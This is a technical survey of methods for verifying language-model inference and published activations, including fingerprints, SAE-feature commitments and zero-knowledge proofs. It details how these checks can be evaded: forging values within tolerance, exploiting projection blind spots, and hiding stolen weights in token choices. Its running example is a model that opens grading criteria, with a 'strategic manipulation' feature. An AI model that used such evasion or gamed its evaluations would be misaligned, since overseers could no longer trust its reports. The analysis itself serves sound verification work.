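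The raw vectors for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B take up 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as much as the fingerprint. In an example from Ong and colleagues, the raw tensors would fill 6.7 TB. That is about 410 million tokens if each vector has 8,192 bf16 numbers, and the fingerprints for those tokens would take up 3.3 GB.

Prime Intellect, the company that developed TOPLOC, used a second version of it to check the work of more than 1,250 GPUs that volunteers and companies contributed to its SYNTHETIC-2 project. The GPUs ranged from consumer RTX 4090s to H200s, so requiring identical bytes would not have worked.

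Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, object that TOPLOC's verifier needs the weights and a powerful GPU, and that the fingerprints expose internal states. Their system commits to activations with polynomials in several variables and checks openings without rerunning the model. For LLaMA2 it adds less than 1% to the provider's running time, and they report up to 48% better robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method. But they acknowledge that the commitment checks alone don't establish where the values came from, and a Merkle root doesn't either.

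The privacy objection is serious for interpretability, because anyone who has a published fingerprint can attempt the guessing attack, even without matching hardware. A laboratory with a confidential transcript should therefore put the fingerprint in a salted leaf and open that leaf only to the verifier.

### DiFR's activation fingerprint

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", includes two methods. *Activation-DiFR* compresses a token's whole vector instead of selecting its largest entries. The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix *P*, which has *k* rows at right angles to each other and one column for each of the vector's *D* numbers. The provider computes its activation vector *a* and sends *Pa*. The verifier reruns the model to get its own vector *â* and measures the distance

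d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

With *D* = 4,096 and *k* = 8, the provider sends eight numbers per token. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections approximately preserve relative distances if *k* is large enough, but with only eight rows the distance for a single token is noisy, so the verifier usually averages over several tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some runs were honest, using the advertised settings on different GPUs or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as 4-bit weights or an 8-bit cache for attention's keys and values. The table shows how well Activation-DiFR separated honest from faulty runs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model on which this was hardest. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random faulty batch has a larger distance than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and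 1 is perfect. The "strict" columns are limited to thresholds that reject fewer than 1% of honest batches.

| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache | 8-bit cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

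Two tokens are nearly enough to detect 4-bit weights. The results are weaker for a claim about one feature at one token. With a single token, a verifier that can tolerate few false alarms can hardly distinguish the 8-bit cache from honest noise (first row).

TOPLOC's fingerprints can also detect these faults, but they need more data. To detect the 8-bit cache in Llama-3.1-8B with a strict AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needs 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needs 0.63. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with an A100 on one side and an H200 on the other, the figures are 7.25 and 32 bytes. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated a separate classifier for each case. They attribute TOPLOC's difficulties with quantized models to its use of one set of thresholds for every model.

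The projection maps 4,096 dimensions to eight, so a vector can change in 4,088 independent directions without changing the fingerprint. This weakness matters more for interpretability than for commercial audits. A provider that runs a cheaper model to save money can't easily exploit it, because it would have to run the right model to know the correct fingerprint. But a laboratory that wants to exaggerate a feature has already run the right model. If it knows the seed, it can add almost any feature's direction to the vector, minus the small part that would change the fingerprint.

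Choosing the seed after the laboratory has committed to the complete vectors prevents this. TOPLOC has a similar gap, because its fingerprint keeps only 128 of the 131,072 numbers, which may include none from some tokens, and covers only the last layer. A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the laboratory ran the right model on the right text, but the laboratory could still publish altered vectors for layer 20.

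For interpretability, it is therefore safer to commit to the exact activations and compare them approximately, as AFTUNE does. The verifier checks each opened layer-20 vector against the salted Merkle root, then compares all 4,096 numbers with those from its own rerun. This takes 8,544 bytes per token instead of a few, which is manageable for a handful of transcripts.

### Checking the tokens instead

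Activation fingerprints can't show that the model wrote the text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) that a provider could write any text, feed it through the model and compute valid fingerprints. In the "strategic manipulation" example, a laboratory could invent the transcript and still correctly report the feature's value on it.

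*Token-DiFR*, the second method in DiFR, addresses this. Many inference engines choose each token by adding random noise to every logit and taking the largest total. A seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed and sampling settings can repeat the choice. The score is the verifier's largest total minus its total for the provider's token. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.2 for "Rome", 5.1 for "Milan" and 1.0 for "banana". "Rome" would score 0, and "Milan" would score 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. "Banana" would score 4.2, which rounding is much less likely to explain.

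In these tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the provider needed to send only the reply. But a matching token gives little information about the activations that produced it, so the verifier needs many more tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, detecting 4-bit weights took about 300 tokens, compared with two for Activation-DiFR.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures only the tokens' probability under the model, and a provider with a 4-bit model can pass it by adjusting the sampling temperature until the average looks right. The same trick didn't work against Token-DiFR. For an interpretability claim, the laboratory would have to record the seed and sampling settings with the root. The laboratory could still try many seeds and publish the most striking transcript, so it would be better to fix the seed in advance.

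### How wide should the tolerance be?

DiFR's verifier sets its threshold by measuring how much honest runs differ. The more kinds of hardware and software it accepts as honest, the larger the differences it has to allow. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run with Hugging Face's software had an average Token-DiFR score of 0.06, while a run with 4-bit weights averaged 0.05. Any threshold on this average that accepts the Hugging Face run would also accept the 4-bit run, so the researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main comparison for this model.

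Even without those runs, the mix of A100 and H200 results made small changes hard to detect. After 10,000 tokens, the AUC for detecting an increase in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was only 0.77. When both sides used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change.

A mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B and found large deviations at three of them. Two of those three companies used an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explains much of the difference.

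TAO, the dispute system that searches for the first operator with too large a deviation, sets a separate tolerance for each operation. Yao and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. The first is a mathematical limit on rounding error. If a computer adds *n* numbers one after another, the error is at most

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

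Here *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit floats. If 4,096 numbers have absolute values that add up to 4,096, the limit is about 1, assuming that every rounding error goes in the same direction. If the errors are random and partly cancel, a limit of about 0.06 holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

The second way is to run 50 sample inputs on several GPU types, record the largest differences between the GPUs' results and multiply by three for safety. For language models, these measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical limits.

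Yao and colleagues then attacked both by altering the intermediate values of Qwen3-8B within the permitted range to try to make it choose a different next token. Up to 12.6% of attempts succeeded with the worst-case limits, and up to 2.4% with the probabilistic ones. With the measured thresholds, none of the 1,250 attempts succeeded, and the system didn't dispute any of 1,000 honest runs. Zero disputes in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

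With the threefold safety margin, the failed attacks still closed about a tenth of the gap between the model's preferred token and the attacker's, or around two logits. That wasn't enough to change the token, but an interpretability claim may depend on a much smaller change. These tests also used 32-bit arithmetic, and the tolerance for bf16 activations would have to be wider.

Rinberg and colleagues measure the remaining freedom by considering a hacked server that hides stolen model weights in its replies by choosing among plausible tokens. With token checks, the thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic from Qwen3-30B-A3B for hidden data. They estimate that leaking a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days on a server with enough traffic to leak it in about a day without the checks. This makes the attack much less attractive, but the thief can still hide some data as long as the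 verifier accepts approximate matches.

### What can change within the tolerance

TOPLOC's thresholds allow fairly large changes. A bf16 mantissa has 128 steps, so moving a number by seven steps changes it by about 3–5%. A forger could move most of the 128 recorded values by this much and still pass, as long as few of them changed exponent.

A forger can also exploit a limit on the distance between complete vectors. Suppose a vector has length 100 and the verifier accepts a distance of 1. An SAE computes a feature's value by multiplying the vector's numbers by a list of weights and adding the results. If the list of weights has length 1, the forger can change the feature by up to 1 by moving the vector in the direction of the weights. Honest rounding errors of the same total size would point in a more or less random direction, so in 4,096 dimensions they would change the feature by only about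 1/64, or 0.016. A forger could therefore turn off a feature that is 0.6 above its activation threshold and still pass the check, even though ordinary rounding errors would leave that feature on.

These are some of the quantities that could change:

| Reported quantity | Possible change within the tolerance |
|---|---|
| A feature just above its activation threshold | It becomes inactive |
| The weakest feature kept by a "top *k*" SAE | Another feature takes its place |
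| A transcript flagged at the 99th percentile | It falls just below the cutoff |
| A probe's score near the decision boundary | The predicted label flips |
| A small difference between a patched and an unpatched run | The effect disappears or changes sign |

The last row is especially sensitive to error because the tolerance applies to each run separately. If a patch changes a feature by 0.05 and each run could be off by 0.03, the combined error could be as large as 0.06, enough to account for the whole effect. Errors of that size wouldn't change whether a feature with a value of 12 exceeds a threshold of 2.

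A verifier that has the weights can reduce the problem by computing the reported quantity from its own activations. If the laboratory reports a feature value of 3.2 and the rerun gives 3.19, the small difference between the vectors hardly matters. The verifier can also measure how much the feature varies between honest runs and set a separate tolerance for it. In the example above, that tolerance might be 0.05 instead of 1, which would expose a forger who had moved the feature by 0.6.

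## Committing to sparse autoencoder features

A laboratory can commit to SAE features instead of the activations they come from. The committed data are then in the form that an interpretability claim uses, and a verifier compares a few dozen numbers per token instead of thousands. Liu's protocol for detecting substituted models (preprint, April 2026) commits to features in this way.

### From features to a score

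The protocol has six steps:

1. The provider names the model it will serve, a layer of that model and a public SAE for the layer.
2. For every token, the provider runs the layer's activation vector through the SAE and keeps the 32 strongest features. It records each feature's number in the SAE's dictionary and its value.
3. The provider hashes each token's features together with the token's position and some session data, including a nonce. These hashes are the leaves of a Merkle tree.
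4. The provider publishes the root.
5. The verifier picks positions at random, and the provider opens them.
6. The verifier scores the opened features against a library of 96 reference prompts and rejects the provider if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

The reference prompts, which Liu calls "probes" (unrelated to the trained classifiers of that name), come from published research on how models carry out particular tasks. In one task, the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. For each prompt, the library lists the 32 features that are strongest when the advertised model processes it, with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each feature's value over a range of honest runs.

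If the provider's data contain a listed feature with value *v*, the penalty for that entry is |*v* − *μ*|/*σ*. If the feature is missing, the penalty is |*μ*|/*σ*, as if its value were zero. The score is the average penalty over all 96 × 32 = 3,072 entries.

Suppose a library has one prompt and two features, one with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5, the other with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.2. A run that gives 10.5 and 4.1 has penalties of 1 and 0.5, so it scores 0.75. If the second feature is missing, its penalty is 20 and the score rises to 10.5.

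### Why the root has to come first

The provider has to publish a root for every session before it knows which sessions the verifier will audit, so it needs features for every token of every session. If it could wait for the audit request, it could serve every customer with a small model and run the advertised one only on the audited sessions, say 1% of the total.

SVIP, the scheme that Liu criticises, has no such commitment. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) designed it for marketplaces where small companies rent out computing power. The marketplace trains a small network that turns the advertised model's last-layer vectors into 1,024 numbers, or about 4 KB. The provider sends these numbers to the customer, who runs them through a second small network and compares its prediction with a target that depends on the prompt and on a secret the provider doesn't have.

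The scheme depends on that secret because, without it, a provider can search for 1,024 numbers that give the right prediction. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time without using any language model. With the secret, SVIP wrongly rejected 3.0–4.4% of honest answers and accepted fewer than 3% of answers from a substitute. The tests covered five advertised models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. Combining the results of 30 prompts reduces both error rates to less than one in 100,000, assuming the provider uses the same model throughout.

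In Sun and colleagues' protocol, the provider sends the numbers with the reply, not after it, so the timing is less of a weakness than Liu suggests. But the numbers cover only the prompt. A dishonest provider can run the advertised model on the prompt, send the correct numbers and write the reply with a cheaper model. Sun and colleagues suggest that future work cover the reply too.

Liu's tree covers the reply, but a provider can still cheat by writing the reply with the small model, feeding the finished text through the advertised model and committing to the resulting features. Liu measured this on a single RTX 3090 GPU, with 200 prompts and replies of 96 tokens. Cheating took 97% as long as honest service, so a provider has little reason to do it.

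The saving could be much larger on other systems, because a model can process a finished reply several times faster than it can generate one. If the small model costs a tenth as much as honest service and the pass over the finished reply costs a quarter as much, the provider saves 65%.

Liu also compared the two approaches using 11 substitutes. An SVIP-style check accepted all 11, while the new protocol rejected them all. But the comparison assumes different behavior from the cheating provider, which answers the SVIP-style verifier with the advertised model but commits to the substitute's own features under the new protocol. A provider that used the advertised model in both cases would pass both checks.

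A laboratory making an interpretability claim has already run the advertised model, so the compute needed to run it doesn't deter tampering. Committing to a root early still makes tampering harder. Suppose an outsider asks about token 640 of a transcript, where the model opens a file of grading criteria. A laboratory that hadn't committed to a root could lower the "strategic manipulation" feature at that token after hearing the request. To do so under an earlier commitment, it would have had to anticipate the request or alter many tokens in advance. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also puts the commitment first, for proofs of individual layers in models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters.

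### Tests on three models

Liu tested the protocol with these models:

| Advertised model | Layer | Honest runs | Threshold | Lowest reported score of a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 112 | 1.509 | 4.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 64 | 1.09 | 105.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 64 | 1.09 | 43.70 |

For Qwen3, the features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a feed-forward block from its input.

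The abstract lists 17 substitutes, while the full results list 33 because they separately count versions of the same substitute trained with different settings. Some were smaller models from the advertised model's family, with their vectors converted to the right width. Others came from different families and used a mapping to make their activations resemble the advertised model's. Liu trained others to imitate those activations, in some cases with access to the scoring rule. The protocol rejected all of them. The substitute that came closest to passing was a trained imitator of Qwen3, which scored 2.8 times the threshold and had become noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

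The most likely error in an interpretability result is loading the wrong snapshot of the right model, and most of these substitutes don't resemble that error. The one that comes nearest is Gemma-2-2B-it, the version of Gemma-2-2B that Google trained to follow instructions. The protocol rejected it on every run, but its score on an older scale was 2.3 times the threshold, one of the narrowest margins among the substitutes for Gemma-2-2B.

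Other evidence also suggests that SAE features are good at telling such versions apart. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning. Their activations pointed in almost the same direction, but the SAE features extracted from them differed significantly. A loose comparison of raw activations might therefore accept a wrong snapshot that a comparison of features would detect.

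In Liu's tests, encoding and committing to the features made a forward pass take 18.5% longer for a single request and 2.1% longer for a batch of 32.

Liu puts the payload at 224 bytes per request. This would fit either a 32-byte root and one token's features at six bytes each (four for the feature's number and two for its value), or the seven sibling hashes on one path in a tree for a 96-token reply. A message with the root, features and path would take 448 bytes, which is still small.

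### How reliable is the threshold?

Liu set the threshold at the highest score among the 112 honest Qwen3 runs, so none of those runs could exceed it, and the absence of false alarms among them is not a test result. Liu also gives a 95% upper limit of 2.64% on the false-alarm rate. This limit is valid even for a threshold chosen this way, provided the runs are independent and future runs resemble them.

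Neither condition seems to hold. The original 64 runs fall into 16 groups of four, and scores within a group correlate at 0.88. If each group of four among the 112 runs counts as one run, there are only 28 runs, and the upper limit rises to about 10%.

Liu first set the threshold at 1.13, based on 64 runs that scored at most 1.12. The next 48 honest runs used another machine and new random seeds, and 24 of them scored above 1.13, so they would have failed. Liu attributes most of the shift in scores to the seeds, since changing the attention kernel moved the median score by only 4.6%. The new threshold of 1.509 includes these runs, but nobody has tested it on a third set.

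The two Gemma thresholds agree to within 0.0001, which Liu takes as evidence that the threshold doesn't depend on the model's size. But changing the seeds and machine raised the highest Qwen3 score by about a third, so one would expect two separate samples of 64 runs on different models to differ more. Liu promises to release the code on publication, and the agreement would be worth checking then.

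The evidence so far comes from a single-author preprint that nobody seems to have replicated. The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, although the protocol is motivated by the example of a provider that advertises a 70-billion-parameter model and serves a much smaller one. Liu writes that no SAE for a model of that size was public at the time. But *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession* describes a 2025 replication study that included a brief SAE analysis of Llama 3.3 70B, so a larger test may already be feasible. Replication should be cheap, since the GPU time for the Gemma-2-9B experiments cost $2.43.

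### A problem with the score

A more basic difficulty with the scoring rule is that the library refers to 1,472 different features, but a leaf holds only 32. Even a well-chosen set of 32 matches fewer than four of the 32 entries for an average prompt, and every missing entry adds a penalty. Liu calculates that no set of 32 features can score below 44.24 on Qwen3. The paper presents this as a reason a provider can't invent features without running the advertised model.

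The same limit applies to an honest token, which also has 32 features, so it would score at least 44.24 and the verifier would reject it. Yet the honest runs scored between 0.24 and 1.51. Those scores seem to come from running the 96 reference prompts themselves and comparing each with its own library entries.

If the provider may submit a separate set of features for each prompt, a forger can copy the published means and score close to zero without running any model. The limit of 44.24 doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when one set of features must match all 96 prompts. It is also unclear how the verifier should score an ordinary token from a customer's reply.

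A verifier could avoid the problem by keeping the reference prompts secret and sending them disguised as ordinary requests. The provider would commit to the prompts' features without knowing which requests were tests, and would have no published mean values to copy. Liu suggests secret prompts as a future improvement. In one experiment, Liu hid a third of the prompts from a substitute during its training. It scored 57.92 on the hidden prompts and 54.56 on the others. But a provider that matched no entries would score 57.38 on the whole library, so the substitute failed on both groups and the experiment provides little evidence about the value of secrecy.

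An interpretability claim doesn't require the reference prompts if a verifier can rerun the model and compare the opened features with those from the rerun. The verifier then needs to know how much the features differ between honest runs.

### How much honest features vary

Liu measured how much feature vectors differ across backends with different number formats and attention kernels. The median difference was 2.1% and the 95th percentile was 6.5%, so the verifier has to compare the opened values with a tolerance.

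These percentages are for a token's whole feature vector, and a single feature can change by a much larger percentage. Suppose a token has 32 active features, each with a value of 10. The vector's length is 10 × √32, or about 56.6, and 6.5% of that is 3.7. If the difference is spread evenly across the active features, each changes by 0.65. If it is all in one feature, that feature can drop from 10 to 6.3.

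Weak features are even less certain. If one feature has a value of 100 and the other 31 have a value of 5, the vector's length is about 104. A 6.5% difference is about 6.7, which could be enough to reduce one of the weak features from 5 to zero. Liu's percentages don't measure how often the difference falls mostly on one feature, but a claim that a weak feature was active needs more support than the average drift provides.

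Some features vary far more than others. For Gemma-2-2B, the standard deviation of a feature's value across honest runs was 13.76 at the 95th percentile and 624 at the maximum. Other features hardly varied, which caused a different problem. Liu's first calibration used only eight honest configurations, and the measured standard deviations of several features were almost zero. Ordinary rounding differences in new runs then counted as more than 1,000 standard deviations, and some honest runs scored about 58. Calibrating with 32 configurations fixed this.

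A laboratory that reports one feature on one transcript should therefore measure how much that feature varies across every setting that might differ in the verifier's run, and eight runs may be too few to do this.

A low overall score can't replace this check, because the average is insensitive to single features. A typical honest Qwen3 run scored 0.677. The median entry in the library has a mean 22.78 standard deviations from zero, so deleting that feature adds only about 0.007 to the score. A forger could delete more than 100 such features and stay below the threshold. This tolerance is reasonable for identifying a model, but it would let a dishonest laboratory delete a single embarrassing feature without exceeding the threshold.

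### What the leaves cover

Liu acknowledges that the root doesn't tie the features to the stated input. Every opening would still succeed if a laboratory deleted an awkward instruction from the prompt, ran the model on the shorter version and committed to the resulting features as though they came from the original.

The leaves also don't contain the activation vectors, so a verifier can't check the SAE's part of the calculation separately. If each leaf included a hash of the vector, the laboratory could open the vector and the verifier could compute the features from it. For Gemma-2-9B, the SAE has 131,072 features and takes vectors of 3,584 numbers, so its encoder's main matrix has about 470 million weights. These weights take up less than 1 GB in bf16, compared with about 18 GB for the model.

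Committing only to features saves space. One token's 32 features take up 192 bytes at six bytes each, whereas its activation vector in Gemma-2-9B takes up 7,168. But if a trace contains only one SAE's features, researchers can't apply a different SAE to it later, even if they train a better one.

Committing to only 32 features also limits which claims the commitment can support. On average, 114 features of the Gemma-2-9B SAE are active at each token, so the leaf omits 82 of them. If the "strategic manipulation" feature is missing from an opened leaf, it may have been inactive, or it may have been active but ranked below the top 32. To show that a feature was inactive, a laboratory needs to commit to all the active features or to the activations themselves.

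Liu tested whether the 32 features matter to the model's behaviour by deleting those associated with one type of task and measuring how much the model's predictions changed on that task compared with others. On Liu's measure of specificity, where a general effect would score 1, the effect scored 4.35 for choosing the right name in a sentence, 2.14 for recalling facts and 1.73 for syntax. It scored −0.78 for induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, so the 32 features did not isolate that behaviour. Liu therefore claims only "partial" auditability, for tasks that depend on a few local features. These tests show that some committed features affect the model's output, but they don't confirm the label of any particular feature.

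### What unopened leaves hide

Every leaf contains the same session nonce, and the verifier needs it to check an opening. The nonce therefore protects the unopened leaves no better than a single shared salt would.

In Liu's setting, the model and the SAE are public, so an attacker can use the left-to-right search for the text, with the SAE as one more step before hashing. Guessing the features directly would be infeasible, because an SAE with 16,384 features has about 2³³⁰ ways to choose 32 of them, before counting their values.

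This may not matter when customers audit their own sessions, since they already know the text. A laboratory that uses the protocol for a confidential transcript should add a separate salt to each leaf, as in Song's design.

Opened leaves also reveal information about the transcript more readily when they contain SAE features than when they contain raw activations. Researchers train SAEs to produce interpretable features, and many public SAEs come with feature descriptions. If the strongest features at a token represent chemistry, a warning and a person's name, the outsider learns something about the transcript without guessing any text. A raw activation vector contains at least as much information, but it takes more work to interpret.

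## Proving the whole computation in zero knowledge

The checks described so far require an outsider with the weights, or a trusted chip on the provider's premises, to rerun at least part of the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider does the extra computation and produces a file that anyone can check without the weights or a GPU. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere, and released it in November 2026.

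### From committed weights to a checked reply

FlashProve produces a *zkSNARK*, a zero-knowledge proof that is short compared with the computation and needs no exchange of messages between prover and verifier. It works in four steps:

1. The provider converts the model to a function that uses only integers, commits to its weights and publishes the commitment. Each client downloads it once (6.5 MB).
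2. The provider answers a request and keeps the text.
3. Later, the prover feeds the text through the integer model in a single pass, commits to the intermediate values and proves that they follow from the text and the committed weights.
4. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

Solberg explains that, by default, a proof checks one token, the one the integer model ranks highest after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply by a looser rule. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed.

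A client who accepts a default proof knows that the committed integer model would pick this next token given this text. The proof hides the weight values but not the architecture. It also doesn't show that the commitment belongs to the advertised model, so Ticong advises clients to get the commitment from a trusted party, not from the service they are checking. A provider who cuts a reply short can still prove the shorter reply.

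### Why a few random checks are enough

A few random openings of an ordinary Merkle tree will usually miss a single false leaf. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by encoding the data before building the tree, so that one false number changes most of the entries.

The encoding is a *Reed–Solomon code*. It treats the numbers as points on a polynomial and adds further points from the same curve. The pieces of the toy tree, 12, 7, 30 and 5, fix one cubic polynomial modulo 101 at positions 0 to 3. Continuing it to position 7 gives the first row below. The second row starts with 32 in place of 30:

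| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True data | 12 | 7 | 30 | 5 | 58 | 12 | 94 | 26 |
| One false number | 12 | 7 | 32 | 5 | 46 | 73 | 4 | 60 |

Two different cubics can agree at no more than three positions, so any change to the data alters at least five of the eight entries. If the prover extends 1,024 numbers to 2,048 in the same way, a single false number alters at least 1,025 of them, and 40 random openings miss all of these less than once in a trillion attempts. A cheating prover could commit to a list that does not lie on any such curve, so the proof includes a *proximity test*, which shows that the list is at least close to a valid one.

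The numbers also have to satisfy the model's billions of equations. Proof systems of this kind multiply each equation by a random weight, add them up and check the sum. If one equation is off by 2 and its weight is 37, the sum is off by 74. A prover who fixed the numbers before learning the weights has almost no chance of making the errors cancel.

The prover gets the random choices by hashing its own commitments, and random masks hide the entries it opens. The masks on the weights protect only a limited number of openings. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the provider has to commit to the weights again.

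### What it cost on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, using a version with 4-bit weights that a third party had published. The figures below come from Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

| Task | Result |
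|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | about 39 minutes, once |
| Proving one request alone | 17.41 tokens per second, or about 59 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111.23 tokens per second, or 221–226 seconds for the batch |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds with 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds with one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | about 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

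The prover ran on a single H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of main memory. This is little hardware for a 400-billion-parameter model, but it is enough because the prover loads the weights in segments and its work depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters that each token uses.

The last row compares proving with vLLM's processing of prompts on eight H100s. Generating text takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio would be lower if proving were compared with generating a reply. Earlier systems were far slower. According to Anthropic's report, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, roughly 900 times as long as FlashProve needs for a single request.

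A 72-fold overhead rules out proving every reply of a busy service, but a laboratory could prove one transcript in about a minute on one GPU. The limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger problem, because a transcript in which a model searches a filesystem for grading criteria is probably much longer. FlashProve also handles only mixture-of-experts models.

*Maverick* (2026), a system unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, avoids the work of generating a proof. The client leaves the large matrix multiplications to the server and checks the results. Suppose the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), the input is (5, 6) and the server returns (16, 39). The client has secretly chosen the multipliers 7 and 2 and computed in advance that 7 times the first row plus 2 times the second is (20, 15). It then needs only two short sums, 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 and 20 × 5 + 15 × 6. Both are 190, so it accepts the result.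 For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores 3.3 GB. The server does no work beyond inference, but only the client can check the result.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's team wrote part of FlashProve in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The Lean proofs establish three properties of the protocol:

- *Completeness:* the verifier accepts an honest prover's proof.
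- *Soundness:* a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- *Zero knowledge:* the proof reveals nothing about the secret weights beyond what the statement itself implies.

The release contains two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast one, for everyday use, is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. A client worried about a bug in the C++ verifier can also run the Lean one.

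The prover has not been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights, for example if the masks weren't random enough. Infobae also reports that Anthropic warned that the time a proof takes to produce may reveal something about the weights. The current version doesn't address this.

Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. A person has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they match the paper's claims, and the release includes a visualizer to help with this. Even a perfect match among the three would not show how closely the integer function resembles the model that customers use.

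### The gap between integers and floating point

Integers suit a proof because their sums don't depend on the order of addition and proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, so FlashProve proves the computation of a closely related integer model rather than the original. On two sets of text from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the integer model's top prediction differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Some of this difference may come from the 4-bit weights.

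If mismatches were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout about once in 1,100 attempts. Anthropic's test is consistent with this. The researchers used the integer model to score 192 stored replies from a conventional floating-point engine, without producing full proofs. According to Ticong, none of the replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The result shows that the two kinds of arithmetic often disagree, so a mismatch alone does not show that anyone swapped the model.

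The looser rule gets around this by accepting tokens that the integer model ranks a little lower, within limits the user sets. But then the proof no longer shows how the text was produced, because a person or another model could have written a reply within those limits.

The mismatched tokens matter less for a claim about activations than they seem to, because the prover supplies the finished transcript and the integer model processes exactly that text, even where it would have generated different tokens. The activations still differ. If a laboratory captured layer-20 vectors in bf16 and published a salted root committing to them, a FlashProve proof for the same transcript would cover a different set of numbers, so it wouldn't show that the published vectors are genuine.

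The laboratory could do the interpretability work on the integer model instead. This would remove most of the difficulty of getting byte-stable activations, since any correct implementation gives the same integers on any GPU and at any batch size. But the laboratory would have to check that its SAE still works on these activations, and its findings would, strictly speaking, apply only to the integer model.

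Alternatively, the laboratory could keep the bf16 activations and show that the integer run gives nearly the same feature value. A small difference would hardly matter for a strongly active feature but could decide the result for a weak one. The laboratory would have to measure this difference for the features it reports, because it can't be inferred reliably from token mismatches. Any tolerance wide enough to cover the change of arithmetic would also give a forger more freedom than one that covers only rounding.

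### Sable proves the arithmetic it serves

Solberg's Sable closes the gap between the served model and the proved model by requiring the provider to serve the integer model. The proved function specifies every rounding step, how the model samples tokens, and when it stops. The random seed depends on a number the client contributes. A proof therefore covers the whole reply and shows that the integer model generated it.

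The integer model is less accurate than the bf16 model. For Qwen2.5-32B, their top predictions matched at 86.3% of positions on WikiText-2, and the integer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Solberg traces about a third of that perplexity gap to the use of 8-bit numbers in one part of the attention calculation. The effect on task scores was smaller. On two Qwen3 models, scores stayed within 1.6 percentage points of bf16 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

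A proof works modulo a prime, so two different integers can count as equal. Modulo 101, for example, 7 and 108 are the same, so a prover could report a sum of 7 when the true value is 108. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and one of its larger sums can reach 2³⁰. Solberg therefore adds bounds to every step and proves that no value can wrap around.

A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. For 16,384 tokens it took 398 seconds. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and one CPU core checks it in 19 seconds.

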